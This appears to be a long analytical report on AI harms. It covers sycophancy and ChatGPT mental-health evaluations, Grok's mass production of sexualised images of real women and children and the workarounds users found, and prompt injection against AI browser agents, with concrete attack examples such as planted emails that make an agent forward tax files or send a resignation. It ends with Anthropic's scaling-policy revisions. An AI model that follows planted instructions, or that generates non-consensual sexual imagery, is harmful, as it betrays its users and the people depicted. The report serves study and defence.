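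The evidence on emotional reliance is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use text or one of two voice modes, and to have different kinds of conversation, for four weeks. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so the study was not fully independent. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and have less contact with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chatted more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) adds that the trial had no control group, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

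The closest outside check on OpenAI's mental health results is *DelusionEval* (2026), by Moore, Mock and colleagues. They collected the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They chose 589 stretches of conversation from these logs, gave each one to other models, and had a language model check the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings. Its judgements matched those of human graders about 78 per cent of the time.

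GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, in 50 per cent of its replies, compared with 32 per cent for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 16 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4. Other companies' models also did badly, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching 64 per cent.

The study also supports OpenAI's warning about long conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failure to discourage a user with suicidal thoughts from self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May, OpenAI reported on "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. These cover self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.

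### Who decides what counts as harm

Most of these figures come from OpenAI, which also defined what counts as a bad answer, trained the model to avoid such answers, and has a commercial interest in the results. The Decoder points to a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 in which OpenAI treated contact with real people as competition for ChatGPT. City AM's *ChatGPT* raises the question of how often the chatbot's interventions actually prevent harm, which a count of compliant answers does not measure.

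Another problem is that OpenAI built the new tests around conversations its existing models had handled badly. Because a model's answers vary, the same model would avoid some of those failures on a second try. *DelusionEval* gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Moore and colleagues also picked conversations that had gone wrong, and 86 per cent of the original replies showed delusional behaviour. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but when they ran it on the same conversations, the figure was 50 per cent. The jump from 27 to 92 per cent on OpenAI's mental health test therefore probably overstates the improvement.

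OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Outsiders cannot measure how often rare problems occur among its 800 million users because they do not have access to the conversations. The company also published figures that embarrassed it, and more than 170 clinicians helped with the work. *DelusionEval*, which used definitions from academic researchers, likewise found later OpenAI models much better than GPT-4o.

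The two sources differ more on how well the models now perform. OpenAI reported over 95 per cent reliability in long conversations for its October 2025 models, while Moore and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in only 63 per cent of the relevant replies. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the gap shows how much the figures depend on the definitions used. It is therefore reasonable to believe OpenAI about the direction of change but doubt its exact percentages.

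OpenAI also expects to revise its definitions and warns that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. If the reported rate of bad answers falls next year, outsiders won't know whether the model improved or the definition narrowed. OpenAI could largely solve this by reporting results under both the old and new definitions for a time and giving outside researchers access to a protected sample of conversations.

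Outside testers can already check parts of the product without OpenAI's data. In October 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). In another test, ChatGPT did not send parents the alerts they were supposed to receive (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

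### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but soon restored it for paying subscribers who objected. Some wanted more time to move their creative work to another model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, though that could be several hundred thousand people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some of them tried to recreate it.

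These users had a fair complaint, because OpenAI had taken away something they valued and relied on. But their preference for GPT-4o is weak evidence that it was good for them, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. Warmth may also be harmful, because training a model to be warm makes it more likely to validate false beliefs, according to research summarised in *Lost in Delusion* (2026). OpenAI used feedback from GPT-4o's admirers to shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so it needed good sycophancy tests for those models too.

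GPT-4o also remained available to other companies through OpenAI's API, the service that lets developers build products on its models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article on a technology news site, gives 14 January 2027 as the date that access ends. Until then, companies can still offer the model to people who don't know that OpenAI has removed it from ChatGPT.

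### Lawsuits and laws on companion chatbots

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. Florida had sued in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit by Texas. A California court is handling many of the private cases together. If the parties in any of these cases have to exchange evidence, OpenAI may have to hand over internal test results that it would never have published.

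Legislators have focused on companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. Many of the laws are broad enough to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared the laws of twelve states in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Three of the laws are already in force, and nine are due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI system, and to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. Only Oregon requires providers to draw on clinical best practice when a user remains suicidal after receiving crisis resources.

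California has gone further with Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. As Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, from July 2027 operators that allow children to use their chatbots must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or "substantially modified" one. They must also undergo independent audits. The law makes reassessment mandatory, but an operator could easily judge an update like the one in April 2025 too minor to require it. OpenAI had expected that update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it.

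From 1 January 2027, a new New York law will ban companion chatbots from flattering users under 18, encouraging them to keep secrets or pretending to have emotions, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The attorney general can sue developers who break the law, and penalties include shutting down the chatbot. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. The attorney general and the courts may therefore have to decide when praise for a child's essay becomes flattery.

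## Grok and sexual images of real people

The April 2025 version of ChatGPT mainly put its own users at risk, but a feature added to the chatbot Grok eight months later harmed people whose only link to it was that somebody had a photograph of them. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X, formerly Twitter. In late December 2025, X users got an "edit image" button that let them alter pictures on the platform, according to Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). They could also send a picture to Grok's public account and ask for changes. Many asked it to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly.

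On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and demand for Grok's images surged. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026).

Software for making fake sexual images of real people already existed. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for this material, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. X made this kind of abuse free, easy and public on a network with a huge audience. An assessment of only what image models can do would have missed most of the increase in risk.

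### What X had assessed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual reports X has produced under this law mentioned Grok as a risk. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform as a low risk. X also treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

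Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X could argue that Grok is a separate service and doesn't belong in these reports. Vergnolle's conclusion is persuasive for the edit button and the Grok account, which people use inside X, but less obviously so for the standalone Grok app. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

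Since March 2025, UK law has required X to assess the risk of illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is examining whether X updated its assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Giving X's users an image editor looks like a significant change, but Ofcom has not yet published a finding.

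### How many images

The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, made separate estimates.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analysed | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
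| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million, including about 23,000 of children |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The CCDH also used AI to help classify its sample of 20,000 images. It counted 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied that share to all 4.6 million images.

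With a random sample this large, chance would typically shift the total by no more than about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images. Its 95 per cent range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for classification errors, and it can be hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19.

The CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so a picture like Musk's would count. The estimate of three million covers all sexualised images, and the number made without consent is unknown. Both estimates also leave out images people made privately in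 Grok's app or on its website.

The order of magnitude is still well supported. The Times's estimate works out at 200,000 images a day and the CCDH's at about 270,000. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an earlier analysis that found up to 6,700 images an hour in late December, or about 160,000 a day if that rate held. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81 per cent showed people who appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reports.

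### Restrictions and their gaps

X first limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues, or 9 January according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that X holds subscribers' payment details, so it could in theory identify abusers more easily.

The number of images Grok posted fell sharply, but reporters at The Verge and Ars Technica found that free users could get around the limit by editing pictures on X's desktop site or by long-pressing an image in the app (Ars Technica's *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing*). The separate Grok app also remained free. Pictures made in these ways did not appear in the public feed, so some of the apparent drop may only reflect users switching to these methods.

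On 14 January X stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such images where they are illegal. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website still let people make sexual content in private.

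Reuters found that Grok would produce sexualised images even when the user said that the person shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on another investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform.

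In its defence, X said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Grok usually refused to produce full nudity, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, and the second restriction stopped most of the bikini edits on the public account. But X added that restriction within about two weeks of the surge, which suggests it could have launched the feature with a similar restriction.

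PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* reports that Musk accused the UK of wanting to suppress free speech. The objection has some force against a court order blocking X, the most drastic remedy in UK law, because it would also block a great deal of lawful speech. The objection is much weaker against a filter that stops people from generating images of strangers undressed.

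### The investigations

By 22 January, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations. Several countries had also threatened to suspend X and Grok.

Ofcom (2026) opened its investigation on 12 January. Three days later it called X's new restrictions "a welcome development" but continued the investigation. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material, and set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had found that some users could access pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed the problem. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

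As of its October update, Ofcom had made no finding on the Grok images themselves. If it decides X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. It can then impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK's Information Commissioner is also investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

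Ofcom has also warned that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). This is a serious gap, because the Grok app still allowed sexual edits after X restricted the public account.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act and had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026. Vergnolle argues that this should be one of the easier cases, because nobody seriously disputes that child sexual abuse material is illegal. If the Commission can't enforce the law here, it will struggle to enforce it against disinformation or addictive design.

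Outsiders could count the images in January only because Grok had posted them publicly. Even then, researchers had reason to be wary of studying X. Musk had sued the CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from the platform. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch says that X blocked its research into sexualised images on the platform (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*). The main outside check on images made in private is a regulator with the legal power to demand information.

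### The EU ban on nudification tools

When the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024, its short list of prohibited practices did not include nudification tools, which digitally undress people. On 19 November 2025, about a month before the Grok scandal, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, mainly to simplify the rules. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on 7 May 2026 to include a ban on nudification tools (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

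The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits the sale, launch or use of AI systems that generate or alter two kinds of material:

- realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent
- child sexual abuse material, as an existing EU directive defines it, unless national law provides a defence

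A provider breaks the rule if it intends the system to make such material, or if the system's design makes this a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. A person or organisation using a system breaks the rule only if they use it for the purpose of making such material, not if the result is accidental.

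The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures, pictures of people nobody could identify, or partial nudity that leaves the intimate parts covered. That last exception would exclude many of the images Grok made of adults. For example, the ban doesn't apply to a realistic picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, even if she never agreed to the edit, unless the pose amounts to sexually explicit activity. The CCDH counted such pictures among its three million. Other laws may still forbid them.

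The EU has a clearer legal route to regulating Grok than the UK. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive power to supervise providers of AI systems built into very large platforms. It also supervises most AI systems that run on the provider's own model, which should cover the separate Grok app. It can inspect a provider's premises, appoint independent experts and order the provider to give access to a system. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

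The EU has barely begun to enforce its ban on AI nudification apps. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop these apps from spreading through their services, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026)).

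Other countries have relied more on criminal law. Bailie (2026) explains in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* that in England and Wales it is an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. South Korea punishes the creation of sexual deepfakes with up to seven years in prison. The UK also has new offences that cover making or supplying tools for creating such images, and in October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on these offences.

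### Why image abuse needs its own tests

OpenAI's user ratings failed to detect sycophancy because people liked the flattery. Ratings would be even less useful here, since the person who asked for the picture may be delighted with it and the person in it doesn't get to rate it. A company that tests an image editor only on its users' satisfaction could easily count abuse as success. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the network had just had its highest engagement ever.

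A second difficulty is that neither a human grader nor a classifier can reliably judge consent from the image alone. An edit that puts someone in underwear may be a user's joke about themselves, a clothing shop's virtual fitting room or an attack on a former partner, and the finished pictures can look the same. Testers therefore have to examine the request and what the system does to establish consent. Under the EU regulation, tools intended for intimate images are expected to have a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

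Reuters used a simpler approach, with prompts stating that the person had refused, so a tester could count every sexualised image as a failure. This catches only the most blatant requests, because most abusers won't say that their victim objects. A fuller test would also include prompts that don't mention consent and attempts to get around the filter. It would add lawful edits, such as medical images, to check that the safeguards don't block too much. The pass mark has to be strict, because a filter that stopped 99 per cent of the 200,000 sexualised images a day estimated by the Times would still let through 2,000.

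Child sexual abuse material is even harder to test for, because testers usually find out whether a model will produce something by asking for it, and a tester who succeeds may have committed a serious crime. NIST's 2024 profile recommends searching training data as well as testing outputs. A developer can also check whether a system blocks requests before it generates anything, though this can't show what the system would generate if a request got past the block.

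The EU regulation's preamble says that the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check whether a system complies, where national law recognises a defence for such work. The amended AI Act therefore does not by itself protect a tester from prosecution, and a company that tests in several EU countries has to check the criminal law in each one. Meanwhile, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that tracks down child sexual abuse images, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

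## Hidden instructions that misdirect AI agents

X's users asked Grok openly for the images they wanted. In a prompt injection, the user asks for something harmless, but an attacker has planted instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when it reads that material for the user. NIST's 2024 profile lists the attack under information security. The attacker exploits the model's access to the user's accounts, so the model doesn't need to be skilled at breaking into computers.

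### Why a model can mistake data for a command

Suppose a recruiter's software uses a language model to score job applications. The software combines the recruiter's instructions and an applicant's CV into one prompt, which the model processes as a single run of text. If the applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve the application, the model may follow it, because it can't reliably tell the recruiter's instructions from the applicant's text.

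The example comes from David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the user's data so that the database never runs the data as a command.

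Language models have no such separation. Developers can train a model to favour their own instructions, label outside text as data, or scan for known attacks, but these measures only make a mistake less likely. Scanning for known phrases is especially weak because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### How access made the weakness dangerous

A chatbot that can only write replies has few ways to do harm. If a user asks it to summarize a document that contains a planted instruction, the summary may be wrong and the user may believe it, but the chatbot can't send the user's files to anyone.

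Hidden instructions can misdirect an agent that has access to a user's email. In a hypothetical case from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to summarise unread messages. One message contains instructions to forward the user's tax documents to an attacker, and the agent, which can search the mailbox and send mail, does so. A chatbot has the same weakness. To judge how bad an attack could be, David C suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. A company that connects an old chatbot to its email system therefore needs a new risk assessment, even if the model hasn't changed.

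AI browsers give an agent unusually wide access. On 21 October 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. In agent mode, which was first available as a preview to some paying customers, ChatGPT could click, type and move between websites, including those where the user was logged in.

OpenAI warned in its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), that hidden instructions could lead the agent to steal data or take actions the user never intended. It still expected some attacks to succeed after thousands of hours of red teaming. It barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or opening other apps on the computer. Fortune (2025) reported that users were posting examples of successful injections against Atlas within days of the launch.

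### OpenAI's automated attacker

Human testers can't try every page and email an agent might meet. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a language model that the company had trained to attack the browser agent. The process runs in a loop:

1. The attacking model drafts an injection.
2. A simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, including its reasoning and each action it would take.
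3. The attacking model revises the draft and tries again, several times, before it settles on a final attack.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards it for successful attacks, so it gets better at finding them.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent to ignore the attacks that worked, and adjusts its monitoring, standing instructions and other safeguards.
6. The attacking model starts on the new version.

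In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In response to these discoveries, OpenAI released an update to all Atlas users that included a retrained model.

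This is the assessment cycle at its fastest, and each new kind of attack triggers a reassessment. OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because its attacking model can see the browser agent's private reasoning. But an agent trained against the weaknesses an automated attacker finds may still fall for others. OpenAI's account also gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the retraining helped.

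OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Two weeks earlier, David C had written for the NCSC that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) reports that some experts consider the risks "a feature not a bug". OpenAI expects faster testing and repair to keep making attacks harder. David C advises organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model for the job, and fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused before developers adopted better defaults.

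### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who fails can usually try again easily. If the attempts are independent, the earlier formula for harmful answers over repeated runs applies too. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
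| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Cutting the success rate tenfold means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which may not be much harder for someone with an automated tool. Detection can help more. If the system blocks an attacker after ten failures, a 1 per cent success rate gives the attacker about a 10 per cent chance of breaking in before being blocked. David C recommends logging failed actions because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Blocking is harder when the attacker plants one page and waits for thousands of different people's agents to read it.

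### Published success rates

In 2025, buyers had few figures on how well models resisted prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 included some prompt injection scores but didn't show how attack success rates changed with repeated attempts. Google claimed greater resistance in its model card for Gemini 3 but didn't give absolute rates.

Anthropic published more, including results from ART, a benchmark that covered 14 models from several developers. These results appear in *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. For later models, The Decoder reported results from a different test by the security firm Gray Swan. The table combines figures from both sources.

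| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% |
| Computer use | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12.0% |
| Computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | 0.43% |
| ART | Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | 0.6% |
| ART | Claude Mythos Preview | 100 | 4.8% |
| ART | Most vulnerable Gemini model | 100 | 75.6% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
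| Gray Swan | Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 2.8% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Mythos 5 | 15 | 2.6% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |

On computer use, injection attacks succeeded about a fortieth as often against Mythos Preview as against Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, calls it the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

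The ART results also show that attempts are not independent. If they were, a success rate of 0.6 per cent would grow to about 45 per cent over 100 attempts, but the benchmark recorded 4.8 per cent. (The summary elsewhere gives 0.1 per cent for a single attempt, which would still predict about 10 per cent.) A likely reason is that a model resists nearly every attack in most situations but has a few weak spots. Suppose that attacks never work in 95 per cent of situations and work 12 per cent of the time in the rest. The average for one attempt is then 0.6 per cent, and the success rate levels off at about 5 per cent after 100 attempts. Even when the average is low, there may therefore be a few tasks on which a persistent attacker is almost certain to succeed, and a deployer needs to know which ones.

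No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios, and The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes prompt injection as the area of agent safety with the largest gains. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post that Willison (2026) quotes.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is good evidence that the success rate is low, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Mythos Preview had already failed only 1 of 148 browser tests without extra safeguards, so the newer result is hard to tell apart from the older one. Real attackers will also look for situations that the testers didn't include.

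Outside tests of finished products have had worse results. University of Washington researchers tested seven AI browsers in early 2026, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). Since 1995, browsers have used the same-origin policy to stop one website from reading another's data. In four of the seven browsers, instructions hidden on one page could use the agent to get around this policy. In June, the security firm LayerX got all six AI browsing tools it tested to leak data, and most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem, according to Horne's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026).

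These results are consistent with Anthropic's, because a browser may run on a weaker model or give its agent more access than Anthropic's test did. A company choosing a browser therefore shouldn't rely on the model's system card alone. Criminals have also begun to use the technique. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

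### Limits on what agents may do

If some attacks will always get through, the other way to lower the risk is to limit what a misled agent can do. David C recommends limits that ordinary software enforces, because planted text can't change them. One simple rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model should have no more power than the author of the text it is reading. An agent that opens a stranger's email could then summarise it but not send money or search the user's files. This would also prevent many useful jobs, such as paying an emailed invoice, which requires the agent to read someone else's text and have access to the user's money.

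The rules that OpenAI set for Atlas were less strict and left more to the user.

| Rule | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before purchases, emails and some other actions | Costly actions the user didn't want | The user may approve without reading |
| Pausing on sensitive sites, such as banks, unless the user is watching | Unnoticed actions in important accounts | The user may not spot a problem in time |
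| Logged-out mode | Access to the user's accounts | It is optional, and many tasks need a login |
| Administrator approval for Enterprise accounts | Use of Atlas at work | It doesn't cover employees' personal accounts |

Confirmation is the most disputed of these. It gives the user a chance to stop a bad payment, but someone who has approved fifty correct purchases may not read the fifty-first request closely. If the agent writes the request itself, a misled agent may also describe the action wrongly. Having ordinary software show the recipient and the amount would be safer. Confirmation also doesn't cover actions that nobody thought to put on the list. OpenAI advises users to check each request carefully and to avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to handle all their email. This advice is sensible, but following it makes the agent less useful.

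Atlas was off by default for Enterprise customers, so a company had in effect banned it from work accounts unless an administrator enabled it. A hospital or a bank could reasonably follow David C's advice by keeping that ban. A company with less to lose might allow an agent only on public websites. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* recommends giving agents access only to the accounts and pages that each task requires.

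OpenAI retired its Atlas browser in August 2026, less than a year after launch, and moved the browsing agent into the ChatGPT desktop app. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reports that the app's built-in browser can log into accounts and download files, and that a separate cloud browser lets agents work on OpenAI's servers. 9to5Mac adds that the built-in browser supports password management and extensions. At launch, the Atlas agent could not download files or install extensions.

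OpenAI had kept retraining its agents, so better defences may justify the wider access. But a successful attack could now do more damage, and that has to be weighed against the lower success rate. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI's guide to the move, tells administrators to review who can use the new tools and to update their internal documents, but it does not mention prompt injection.

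## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its eight revisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as AI systems that help people make biological weapons. In it, Anthropic has tried to decide in advance what it will do as its models become more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

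Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The table summarises the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible tests and safeguards; six months between tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for state weapons programmes and AI research |
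| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Weaker requirement to guard against insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, separating Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic may still pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the trust that helps oversee Anthropic |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
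| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Disclosure of redactions; fewer staff see complete risk reports |

Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, with version 3.4 still current.

### The if-then design

In 2023 Anthropic had to write rules for dangers that did not exist yet. It made what it calls "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help create dangerous weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

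Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what safeguards such capable models would need. This was a reasonable response to Collingridge's dilemma, since it postponed the decisions Anthropic knew least about. It also meant the company would have to write its most demanding rules just before complying with them became expensive.

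According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic hoped this promise would push its own staff to build safeguards in time and encourage competitors to do the same. It also hoped governments would see the danger and help before models reached the highest levels.

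To find out whether a model had reached a threshold, Anthropic planned to test again after three months or after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. In Anthropic's example, three times the computing power and three times the efficiency make nine times the effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fourfold increase takes

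12 × ln 4 / ln *g* months

At *g* = 9, effective compute would reach the trigger in 7.6 months, so the three-month date would prompt a test first. At *g* = 81, which Anthropic uses to illustrate a doubled rate of progress, it would reach the trigger in 3.8 months, still after a three-month date but before a six-month one. The later move to six months therefore matters less when effective compute is growing very fast, because the compute trigger would prompt a test first.

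Anthropic also wanted a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would trigger a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach a threshold. A model just below the warning level could then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still need 1.5 times as much to reach the threshold.

### The lapses of the first year

In October 2024, when it released version 2.0, Anthropic admitted that it had fallen short of the policy in four ways.

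| Subject | Lapse | Change in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test interval | Finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Interval extended to six months |
| Tests of autonomy | Replaced the tasks named in the policy without updating the policy | Tests no longer fixed in advance |
| Elicitation | Left basic techniques out of some tests | General duty to match the effort of likely attackers |
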